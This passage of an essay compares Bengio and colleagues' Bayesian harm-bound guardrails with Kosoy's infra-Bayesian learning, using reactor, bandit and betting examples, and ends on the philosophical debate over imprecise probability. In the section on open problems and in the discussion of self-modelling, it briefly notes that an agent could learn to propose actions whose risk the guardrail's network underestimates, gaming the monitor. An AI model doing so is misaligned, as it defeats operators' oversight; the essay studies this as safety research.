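With the true theory and a low threshold, there were almost no explosions (which the paper calls deaths). With a threshold of 0.1, explosions were common even though the guardrail used the exact risk of every action. A valid bound on each action doesn't make a long series of actions safe, because the risks accumulate. If each of 25 actions has a 0.1 probability of causing an explosion, the probability of at least one explosion is 0.93. At the reactor's threshold of 0.05, it would still be 0.72.

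The posterior predictive guardrail had no deaths at low thresholds. At higher ones it had many, and it generally earned less than the benchmark.

Results for the plausible set depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, the set contained many theories, and nearly every arm looked dangerous under at least one of them. The guardrail therefore rejected almost every action, which kept deaths and rewards low even at high thresholds. As α rose, the guardrail allowed more actions, and deaths and rewards increased. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. At a threshold of 0.1, rewards eventually fell because so many episodes ended early.

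For intermediate values of α, the plausible set performed much like the posterior predictive. Sometimes it had more deaths and lower rewards, and sometimes the reverse. The cautious-theory guardrail was about as strict as the plausible set with a low α.

This is weak support for using the plausible set in practice. The theorem guarantees that the bound is valid with probability at least 1 − α / (prior of the true theory), which here is 1 − 1,024α. For any α above about 0.001, this is negative and guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.00005. A useful guarantee therefore requires an α at the strict end of the range, where the guardrail may allow the agent to do little.

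In a separate test, the researchers let an agent choose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections or deaths, and compared the bound with the true probability of an explosion. For larger values of α, the bound was valid far more often than the theorem guarantees, but only because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large.

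A likely reason is that an arm with a 0.5 probability of exploding has an average reward close to the explosion threshold, which is unusually high. Most wrong theories would give such an arm a lower reward, and so a lower risk. When the set contains only a few theories, none of them may give the arm a high risk.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem, whose guarantee doesn't apply at such values of α. When α is small enough, the guarantee covers both dangerous and harmless actions. But a developer who chose a larger α because the bound was valid in most tests could end up with a guardrail that fails on the dangerous actions it is meant to stop.

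### What remains unsolved

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list six open problems, one of which is excessive caution. A simple theory might fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from harmless actions, and there is not yet a bound on how much this would hamper an agent. They suggest a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour.

Two other problems are computational: estimating the posterior over a huge number of theories, and then searching for a cautious but plausible one before each action. The researchers hope that neural networks can do both, but they note that finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. Neural networks' estimates also contain errors, so an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

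The remaining two concern what the theories describe. A complete theory of the world would be too large to use, so the researchers want bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. They also need a way to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event that has a probability.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic that more computing power could make a system safer as well as more powerful, because it can bring a network's estimates closer to the true posterior without any new data. This would reduce errors in calculating the posterior, but it wouldn't help if the data themselves had made the true theory look implausible, as in the case of a cracked vessel with a clean record.

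### LawZero's current plan

LawZero's plan still rests on a single posterior, but the guardrail in its latest formal paper no longer takes the worst case over theories.

The 2025 research plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, halves a theory's prior for each extra bit needed to write it down, so of two theories that fit the data equally well, the shorter one gets more weight. The plan adopts the Bayesian posterior but leaves open whether Bayesian methods are "sufficiently agnostic to the choice of theories", and cites books on imprecise probability there.

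The plan is less consistent about how the guardrail should use the posterior. In one place it recommends averaging the probability of harm over all plausible explanations. Elsewhere it proposes blocking any action that is likely enough to violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule.

Averaging over a rule's interpretations can give a different result from using the probability that an action violates at least one of them. Suppose a rule forbids "a release of gas", which is equally likely to mean any release or only a large one. An action has a 0.08 probability of causing some release and a 0.01 probability of causing a large one. The average is 0.045, so a guardrail that averages allows the action if its threshold is 0.05. The probability of violating at least one interpretation is 0.08, so a guardrail that uses this probability with the same threshold blocks the action.

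In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues formally required the network's training objective to have exactly one optimum, the Bayesian posterior. They also required realizability.

The guardrail withholds an answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. The network estimates the probability of harm with and without the answer by approximating the posterior predictive, so a dangerous theory counts only in proportion to its weight. In the reactor example, the hidden crack accounts for more than half of the average harm probability of 0.0038, but that average is still far below a threshold of 0.05.

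A guardrail based on the increase in risk can still be strict. Raising the probability of a release from 0.001 at the current pressure to 0.0038 nearly quadruples the odds, so a guardrail that blocks any change that at least doubles the odds would block this one.

The safety margins in this design allow for the gap between the network's estimate and the exact posterior, whereas the plausible set allows for the gap between the posterior and the truth. The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, where the posterior is used to define which predictors are dangerous. The bound is the product of two quantities that the researchers say nobody can directly compute in practice.

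They also recognise that many individually acceptable answers could together cause serious harm, which is the problem that caused so many deaths in the bandit experiment. Their safety argument therefore assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total added risk within a limit. Developers would have to check this assumption separately for each system and each kind of harm.

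## What if none of the theories is true?

All three harm bounds that Bengio and colleagues prove require the true theory to have a prior above zero. If its prior is zero, Bayes' rule leaves its posterior at zero, whatever the data. The lower bound on its posterior is then also zero, and no choice of α can keep the theory in the plausible set. The guardrail still returns a number, but it may be far below the true probability of harm.

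Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism because they think it is normal for none of the theories to be true. Its hypotheses can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, so a hypothesis can be true without being complete.

### Why the true theory may be missing

The world is too complex for any theory on the list to describe it exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states, and that using it would take far more computation than any agent inside the world has. "Worn seal" and "hidden crack" are also incomplete as theories of a chemical plant, because they leave out the weather, the night shift and the quality of the last delivery.

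The world also contains the learner, and in an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gives two reasons why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. First, an agent that learned what it was predicted to do could do the opposite. Second, an agent has to work with many hypotheses at once, so each must need less computation than the whole agent. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls the second problem irreflexivity. It also affects guardrails, because operators change their behaviour according to what the guardrail blocks, and a complete theory of the plant would have to include the guardrail.

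The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. If an agent called Omega can model another agent, Bob, perfectly, then Bob's model of Omega must be imperfect, since a perfect one would include a perfect model of Bob himself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, found a way for agents to model each other using devices called reflective oracles. Kosoy considers this fragile because the agents must agree in advance on the type of oracle and the prior. An AI that has learned which proposals a guardrail accepts is in a position like Omega's.

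A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can identify a process without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner submits a network of *n* points with every pair connected, the function returns *n* in the first case and 1 in the second, so the learner can tell which function it is. A reply below the post accepts the example but calls such cases contrived. Nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

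That seems right for AI systems that act in the open world, but realizability is easier to arrange in a closed one. For example, the researchers designed the exploding bandit so that the 1,024 possible lists of features included the true one.

### A very hot day

Suppose a plant runs its reactor every day. The probability of a release is 0.001 on ordinary days and 0.20 on the 1% of days that are very hot, when the cooling water is too warm. The learner has 999 theories with equal priors. Each assumes a constant daily rate, from 0.001 to 0.999 in steps of 0.001, so none of them is true.

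The average rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.00299, so the posterior concentrates on the theory with a rate of 0.003. The table shows what happens as records accumulate from this plant and similar plants, if the number of releases is close to its average. The plausible set uses α = 0.00005, which would give 95% assurance if the true theory were on the list.

| Days of records | Releases | Posterior of the 0.003 theory | Highest rate in the plausible set | True probability on a hot day |
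|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 299 | More than 0.9999 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

More data makes the learner more certain but makes the bound worse. In the last row, the true probability of harm on a hot day is about 67 times the bound. It is also four times the guardrail's threshold of 0.05, but the guardrail still lets the reactor run.

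Taking the worst case over plausible theories doesn't help, because the theory with a constant rate of 0.20 stops being plausible almost at once. After 30 days without a release, the records are more than 700 times as probable under a rate of 0.003 as under 0.20. A person who sorted the records by temperature would easily see the problem, because about 20 of the 30 releases in 10,000 days would have happened on 100 hot days. The posterior cannot reflect this pattern, since no theory on the list makes the risk depend on temperature.

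Bengio and colleagues do mention what happens to their result for independent data when the true theory is missing. The posterior then converges to the theories on the list with the smallest relative entropy to the true one. Relative entropy measures how much worse a theory predicts the data, on average, than the truth does. For a yes-or-no event with true probability *p* and predicted probability *q*, it is

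D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For a theory that predicts a constant rate *q*, the relative entropy from the truth, averaged over all days, is 0.99 × D(0.001‖q) + 0.01 × D(0.20‖q). With natural logarithms, this is about 0.0075 for a rate of 0.003 and 0.21 for a rate of 0.20. The second theory is exactly right on hot days, but its average is 28 times as large because hot days are rare. A guardrail needs a theory that is right about the action it is checking, and that action may be unusual.

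The proof of the harm bound for independent data compares the cautious theory with the theory that dominates the posterior. When that is only the closest theory, the proof shows that the bound is at least as high as the closest theory's probability of harm, here 0.003, but not how the bound compares with the true probability of 0.20.

A designer could add a margin to the bound to allow for the error. Some researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, similarly add a term for the distance between the model and the real environment. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires the model to be accurate everywhere, whereas realistic approximations tend to become inaccurate outside particular regions. The plant's constant rate of 0.003 has this problem, since it is wrong by 0.002 on ordinary days and by 0.197 on hot ones. A margin that covered both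 would block the reactor every day.

If the data are not independent, the posterior may not settle at all. Gelb describes a learner that believes a coin has a fixed, unknown bias. It uses Laplace's rule, predicting heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). If heads and tails alternate, the prediction tends to 1/2, which is a tolerable approximation. But suppose there is one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, but every toss in the next run lands on the other side. The learner corrects itself during that run, but when the side changes again, it is wrong for about twice as long as before.

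### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy's standard example of a partial hypothesis concerns an infinite sequence of bits. Someone might have good reason to believe that every even-numbered bit is 0 but know nothing about the odd-numbered ones. The matching credal set contains every probability distribution under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could produce.

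Filan asked why a Bayesian could not just average over the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that an average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits. Any average that an agent can compute also treats those bits as fairly simple. In Kosoy's words, Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

Bayesian learners can sometimes do better than this suggests. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* discusses a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on an idealised Bayesian learner that considers every computable sequence. They proved that it learns a fixed pattern in the even bits of a sequence, even if the odd bits are uncomputable. Whether it also does so when the pattern holds only with some probability was an open question when the essay appeared.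 The learner itself is uncomputable, so the result shows what Bayesian learning can do in principle.

For the plant, one partial hypothesis might be that the probability of a release lies between 0.001 and 0.20 each day and can change from day to day in any way. This differs from a set of constant rates, because ten thousand days with an average release rate of 0.003 would be strong evidence against a constant rate of 0.20 but are consistent with a rate that is usually 0.001 and occasionally 0.20. So the upper probability of harm stays at 0.20, which is valid on hot days.

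The upper probability is also 0.20 on ordinary days, so a guardrail that used this hypothesis alone would never let the reactor run. A second hypothesis might be that the probability is at most 0.002 on days below 35 °C, with no limit specified for hotter days. Both hypotheses can be true, and the distributions that belong to both sets form a third. Under this third hypothesis, which requires no theory of why heat matters, the upper probability is 0.002 on ordinary days and 0.20 on hot ones, so the guardrail blocks only the hot days.

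Infra-Bayesian agents judge a plan by its lower expectation, the smallest average value it has under any distribution in the set:

lower expectation of f = min over μ in the set of E_μ[f]

Here *f* gives the value of each possible outcome. If *f* is 1 when there is no harm and 0 when there is, the lower expectation is 1 minus the upper probability of harm. An agent with several hypotheses can give each one a prior weight, as a Bayesian would, and take the weighted average of their lower expectations. The weights express uncertainty about which hypothesis to use, while each lower expectation assumes the worst case for whatever its hypothesis leaves open.

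Gelb uses a bet to show how this protects an agent from a predictor. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". Omega, the predictor, chooses which one to ask Bob, who gains $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob thinks the bet is favourable. But if the correct answers are independent, both of Bob's planned answers are right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick a question he gets wrong. His average result is then 1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −$0.475. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega's choice could be related to the answers. Any bet has a negative lower expectation, so she declines.

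As with Dalrymple's coin, a Bayesian could avoid the loss with a theory in which the question depends on the bettor's plans. Gelb finds this an odd causal structure to assume, but it is roughly correct here. Ingrid has the advantage of avoiding the loss without having to think of such a theory.

### An update that keeps to the plan

A learner with a credal set also needs a way to take in new evidence. The standard method applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. Kosoy objects that an agent that updates this way and plans for the worst case may abandon its own best plan halfway through.

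For example, suppose a factory processes a batch of material, and a sensor shows green or red with equal probability. An operator can heat or cool the batch if the sensor shows red, and has nothing to decide if it shows green. There are two theories about the material, and there are no grounds for assigning them probabilities. The table gives the usable share of the batch.

| What happens | Theory A | Theory B |
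|---|---|---|
| Green | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Red, then heating | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Red, then cooling | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the sensor shows anything, a plan to heat on red has an average value of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 under theory A and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 under theory B, so its worst case is 0.5. A plan to cool on red has average values of 0.75 and 0.35. Heating is the better plan because the worst case for cooling is only 0.35.

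Now the sensor shows red. If the operator updates each theory separately, the green row no longer matters. The worst case is 0.2 for heating and 0.5 for cooling, so the operator cools the batch, against the plan. The plan was a hedge across both colours. Heating does badly under theory A, but theory A also predicts a full batch on green, which the separate updates leave out.

An agent whose plans survive new evidence is dynamically consistent. Infra-Bayesianism achieves this by adding two numbers to each probability distribution. An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and *b* is an offset. Its value for a plan with outcomes *f* is

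λ × E_μ[f] + b

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that satisfies some technical conditions, and its lower expectation is the smallest value that any member gives. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which λ is 1 and *b* is 0 for every member.

When the agent observes an event L, it keeps only the part of each distribution in which L happens, without rescaling it. It then adds the average value of the branches that did not happen to the offset:

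(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ × E_μ[(1 − L)g])

Here L is 1 where the event happens and 0 elsewhere, and *g* gives the value of each possible history, including those in which the event does not happen. The scale factor now reflects how probable the event was under each theory, and the offset reflects what the plan would have achieved if the event had not happened.

In the factory, each theory gives red a probability of 0.5. After red, the offset is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 under theory A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 under theory B. Heating then has a value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 under theory A and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5 under theory B. Cooling has a value of 0.75 under theory A and 0.35 under theory B. These values are the same as before the observation, so the operator still prefers heating.

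In general, the kept part and the offset add up to the value of the whole plan, because every branch is counted in one or the other. The last step rescales all the a-measures together so that a plan worth 0 everywhere has a lower expectation of 0 and a plan worth 1 everywhere has a lower expectation of 1. In the factory, this means subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.5, which turns the worst cases of 0.5 and 0.35 into 0.8 and 0.5. Applying the same calculation to every value keeps the plans in the same order. If there is only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

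The scale factors and the offsets are both necessary. Suppose one theory gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Without scale factors, the agent would ignore that the first theory gave the observation fifty times the probability. With scale factors but no offsets, the second theory's values would be so small that it would nearly always be the worst case, and it would have the most influence despite predicting worst.

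This consistency has a drawback for a guardrail. A posterior depends only on the prior and the data, but an updated infradistribution also depends on what the agent values and what it would have done in other circumstances. A good result on a branch that never happened can therefore offset a risk on the branch that did. That suits an agent trying to carry out the best overall plan, but someone who wants to know how dangerous the next action is would have to remove these offsets.

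### Regret against the worst case

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* summarises the classical theory, in which the best policy is the one that earns the most in the true environment. If the true hypothesis is only partial, this benchmark has to change, because the hypothesis doesn't determine how much any policy would earn.

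Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, measures regret against the worst case that the true hypothesis allows. The setting is a bandit like Kosoy and Pathak's, where in every round an adversary picks a distribution from the fixed but unknown credal set of the chosen arm. After *N* rounds, the regret is

N × (highest lower expectation of any arm) − (expected total reward)

Regret here is the value of a game between the learner and the adversary, minus what the learner earned. If the best arm has a lower expectation of 0.4 per round, that value is 400 over 1,000 rounds. A learner that earns 400 has no regret, even if the adversary was lenient and another arm would have earned 700.

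Kosoy found an algorithm for arms whose credal sets depend on an unknown point in a space of *Z* dimensions. Its regret after *T* rounds grows in proportion to Z²√T, apart from logarithmic factors and some quantities that describe the shape of the credal sets. Appel and Kosoy reduced this to Z√T. With either bound, the average regret per round tends to zero, and it becomes about ten times smaller after 100 times as many rounds. Regret also grows in proportion to the number of dimensions times √T in the classical version of the problem, where each arm has a fixed average reward. Allowing partial hypotheses therefore doesn't slow the long-run rate of learning, although awkwardly shaped credal sets can make the regret much larger.

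Appel and Kosoy also study environments with several states, where a learner plays many episodes and an adversary influences every step. Their bound on the learner's regret grows in proportion to √T, where *T* is the number of episodes, compared with T^(2/3) for the best earlier result. To cut the average regret tenfold, a learner would need about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times under the old one. Neither this algorithm nor their algorithm for arms is designed to run fast.

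Learning in these algorithms works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some money, and the market's odds are the learner's forecast. If the forecast falls outside the credal set of a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor tends to win. The odds are set so that the total money never changes, so no bettor can keep winning forever, and the forecast can't keep falling outside the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the forecast's total error relative to a true hypothesis is at most ln(2M/δ), where *M* is the number of hypotheses and error is defined by squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the gap between distributions. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this is about 10.6, however many rounds there are. Another bettor wins when the forecast is too optimistic about rewards.

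Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the regret bound applies to all of them. A learner with low regret on every hypothesis therefore earns at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. In the plant, a learner that considered both the broad hypothesis and the one with separate limits for hot and ordinary days would eventually do as well as the more detailed hypothesis guarantees.

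A harm bound concerns the next action, but these results concern average rewards over a long time, so a learner can cause a disaster early on and still have low average regret later. The theorems reduce this problem by limiting the loss in any round or episode. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the simplest case that they leave out. In one environment, the first move X leads to permanent bliss and any other move to permanent misery, and in a second environment it is the other way round. No learner can have low regret in both. The essay calls such irrevocable moves traps. Most of the harms that a guardrail is meant to prevent, such as an explosion, are traps, and the essay notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of them.

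### Tests with bandits

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, describes the first working infra-Bayesian learner. The learner handles small problems with a finite number of outcomes. It stores only the corner points of an infradistribution, since the worst case always lies at one of them. As a check, the researchers gave it a single a-measure in four ordinary two-armed bandits, and its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

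Another experiment used a bandit in which the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chooses new probabilities for both arms in every round, so past rewards don't help predict later ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is certain of a specific pair of probabilities, with the first arm's higher, chooses the first arm and may average only 0.3.

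This is a weak victory, because the researchers had given the Bayesian agents extreme priors. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the same ranges would also favour the second arm. The experiment shows that the intervals alone don't determine a Bayesian's choice. It also shows how rigid worst-case reasoning can be, since the infra-Bayesian agent would keep choosing the second arm even if the first had given higher rewards for a thousand rounds.

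A third experiment, with a trap, is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other does so with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability of reward also has a small chance of a catastrophe that loses the agent 1,000. A safe world has no catastrophes. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better rewarded, but none for whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. The "greedy" Bayesian agent always takes the arm with the highest expected reward.

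| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one in risky worlds when its prior was correct, but it suffered a catastrophe in nearly two-thirds of runs when its prior was badly wrong. A Bayesian agent that explored by Thompson sampling, which means acting on a theory drawn at random from the posterior, did only slightly better with the badly wrong prior. It had catastrophes in 64.5% of runs and a median regret of 595.2.

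Caution lowers reward in the mostly safe worlds. Each choice of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret on average, and the figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds. A median regret of 39.6 therefore means that the infra-Bayesian agent typically took the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds, while the Bayesian agent typically did so once.

The figures also imply that each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of a catastrophe, or an average loss of 10. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm has the higher average reward would then avoid the trapped arm if the agent's probability of a risky world were above 4%, because 0.7 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.3. So a Bayesian designer could have prevented most of the catastrophes with a prior of only 0.1, far from the true 0.99.

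The experiment's main limitation on the question of missing theories is that no theory was missing. The infra-Bayesian agent's set contained both the safe and the risky worlds, exactly as the researchers programmed them. Even the misguided Bayesian gave the risky worlds a prior of 0.01, so realizability held for it as well. A plausible-set guardrail with a small enough α would very probably have included the risky theories. The experiment tests a wrong prior, and no comparable experiment has yet shown that infra-Bayesian agents cope better when the truth is outside everything they consider.

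Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in one box only if it expects the agent to leave untouched a second box containing $1. The agent made the best choice at every level of the predictor's accuracy. But it had been told the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The researchers note that their agent's regret grows in proportion to time, so the agent lacks the √T guarantees of Kosoy's algorithms.

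### How much must a partial hypothesis get right?

Partial hypotheses can be false too. If a pump fails on a hot day and the probability of a release rises to 0.5, the hypothesis with an upper limit of 0.20 is false and its bound is invalid. The only hypothesis that cannot be false allows every probability from 0 to 1, which gives a useless bound of 1.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* argues that useful hypotheses may also have to be very detailed. In the essay's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns, and otherwise expects everything to go as badly as its hypotheses allow. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. It is now doing better than the worst case, so it could burn its hand and still meet its guarantee.

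A coin would not cause errors in a guardrail that counts only harm, but the guardrail's guarantee could have the same kind of slack. If its only true hypothesis allows a release probability of 0.20 every day, a learner whose plant has an average rate of 0.003 could take many needless risks without violating the guarantee. Adding a more specific true hypothesis removes the slack, but somebody has to supply it. To get separate limits for hot and ordinary days, somebody had to suspect that temperature matters. A Bayesian designer with the same suspicion could have added theories in which the rate depends on temperature, and the posterior would have concentrated on the right one.

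The essay considers a general-purpose hypothesis that everything the agent can't model does at most a given amount of harm on average. It is hard to choose the period over which to average. For any fixed period, the world's good and bad spells can grow long enough to make the hypothesis false. If the period grows with the agent's lifetime, the agent may have to spend much of its life testing the hypothesis.

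One defence of partial hypotheses is that they only have to be close enough. The essay illustrates this with a sequence that has a 1 in every position whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1, and a 0 everywhere else. Suppose that 1s are bad for the agent. A classical learner whose theories all have finitely many states has no theory that produces this sequence, so it can behave absurdly on the sequence and still have low regret on all its theories. An infra-Bayesian learner could have the simple hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0. This allows 1s in two-thirds of positions, and about 61% of numbers are square-free, so the real sequence is nearly as bad as the hypothesis permits, which leaves the agent too little slack to behave absurdly and still have low regret.

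It is also reasonable to doubt that a sensible algorithm would waste its slack. Typical learning algorithms follow a policy that is best under some hypothesis that is still plausible, so they would touch the stove only if doing so were best under one of those hypotheses. But a harm bound is meant to avoid relying on such expectations about typical algorithms.

The essay concludes that infra-Bayesian guarantees probably still need a broad class of very detailed hypotheses, but that they improve on a theory that needs a full model of the environment. The hot-day example supports both conclusions. An engineer can check a claim such as "at most 0.002 below 35 °C" against records and physics without a complete theory of the plant, which is also why Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations. But an engineer who never thought of temperature would have had to set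 a single bound for all days. A bound low enough to be useful would have been false on hot days, and a true one would have kept the reactor shut down.

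## Should a rational belief be one probability or a set?

Infra-Bayesians use sets of distributions because no learner can describe the whole world. Philosophers disagree about whether even a perfectly rational person with unlimited time and memory would ever need a set. Some think that thin evidence calls for a range of probabilities. Others think that a rational person always has a single degree of belief, or credence, so a credal set is at best a rough record of it.

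### Evidence too thin for one number

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets that many people rank in a way no single probability can explain. One version uses the urn from the first section, which holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow. Suppose every winning bet pays $90.

| The bet wins if the marble is | Probability of winning | Lowest average payout |
|---|---|---|
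| Red | 1/3 | $30 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $30 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | $60 |

Many people prefer "red" to "blue", and also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Let *r*, *b* and *y* be someone's probabilities for the three colours. If they choose by expected payout, preferring "red" to "blue" means *r* > *b*. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*, a contradiction. But someone with a credal set who ranks the bets by their lowest expected payout across the set will have both preferences.

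What people choose doesn't settle what is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many experimental subjects show Ellsberg's pattern, although some experiments suggest it is rarer than researchers usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer an explanation that doesn't require sets. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often has an advantage, so people may treat the unknown proportion as something the other side can manipulate. A single probability distribution that allows for this manipulation can produce the same choices.

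The philosopher James Joyce argues for sets on the grounds that credences should reflect the evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be biased either way. Someone with precise credences would probably give heads 0.5 for both coins, although only the tested coin's figure rests on data. Someone who uses sets can have a set of values close to 0.5 for the tested coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

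A Bayesian can also represent this difference by how much each credence would change. Under Laplace's rule, one more head raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.67 for the untested coin but only to 0.505 for the tested one. But this gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin, because both bets have the same expected value. A Bayesian can reply that no such reason exists. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, raises the similar worry that someone's evidence about an oddly shaped object can grow while their credence stays the same.

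In 2010, Joyce made a more specific complaint. If every possible bias of an untested coin is treated as equally likely, the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17/101, slightly more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Someone who knows nothing about the coin seems to have no grounds for such a definite claim.

The width of an interval doesn't measure the amount of evidence, though. If one reliable witness says a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one says it favours tails, we have more evidence than before, but the interval may still be wide.

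Precise judgements can also lead to intervals. If two parts of a machine each fail with probability 0.6, and nothing is known about how the failures are related, the probability that both fail can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The usual figure of 0.36 assumes the failures are independent.

Averaging experts' probabilities can destroy a judgement of independence that they all share. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both consider the events independent. On average, each event has a probability of 1/2, but the probability of both is (1/9 + 4/9)/2 = 5/18, more than the 1/4 that independence would require. The events are therefore dependent under the average, though not under either expert's distribution. A set containing only the two experts' distributions preserves their agreement, but a credal set doesn't, because it is convex and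 so includes the average.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a rational belief should be a single probability because there is no good account of how an interval should guide action. Elga holds this even for a case that seems to favour sets. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste looks arbitrary, so an interval such as 0.1 to 0.8 may seem more reasonable.

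The argument uses two bets on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. A person who cares only about money knows that both bets will be offered. They decide whether to accept bet A, then immediately decide whether to accept bet B, without learning anything more about H. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga considers it irrational to refuse both.

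For a person with a single credence *p* in H, the expected gain is 15 − 25p from bet A and 25p − 10 from bet B. Bet A is favourable if *p* is below 0.6, and bet B is favourable if *p* is above 0.4, so at least one of them always is. With a credence of 0.1 to 0.8, the expected gains are:

| Bets accepted | Expected gain across the interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A only | −$5 to $12.50 | −$5 |
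| B only | −$7.50 to $10 | −$7.50 |
| Both | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Someone who judges each bet separately by its worst case refuses both and gives up a guaranteed $5. A more permissive rule might make a bet optional whenever it is favourable under some probabilities in the interval and unfavourable under others, but this also allows a person to refuse both.

Elga considers several solutions and rejects them all. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, here 0.45. The person would then pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. But if the evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it also seems too thin to support a maximum price of exactly $45.

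Another idea is that choices narrow the interval. Refusing bet A might narrow it to 0.6–0.8, which would make bet B attractive. But by the same reasoning, someone unsure about rain would become confident of it by choosing to wear a poncho, or confident of dry weather by choosing a suede jacket, even though their choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

A person could also refuse bet A while planning to accept bet B. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. The money at stake in bet B is the same whether she has just refused bet A or was offered only bet B, so Elga argues that she cannot be free to refuse bet B in one case and not in the other. If breaking a plan costs Sally nothing, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Some philosophers disagree, because people who stick to their plans can do better overall.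 Elga also uses Sally's case to reject the proposal that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not.

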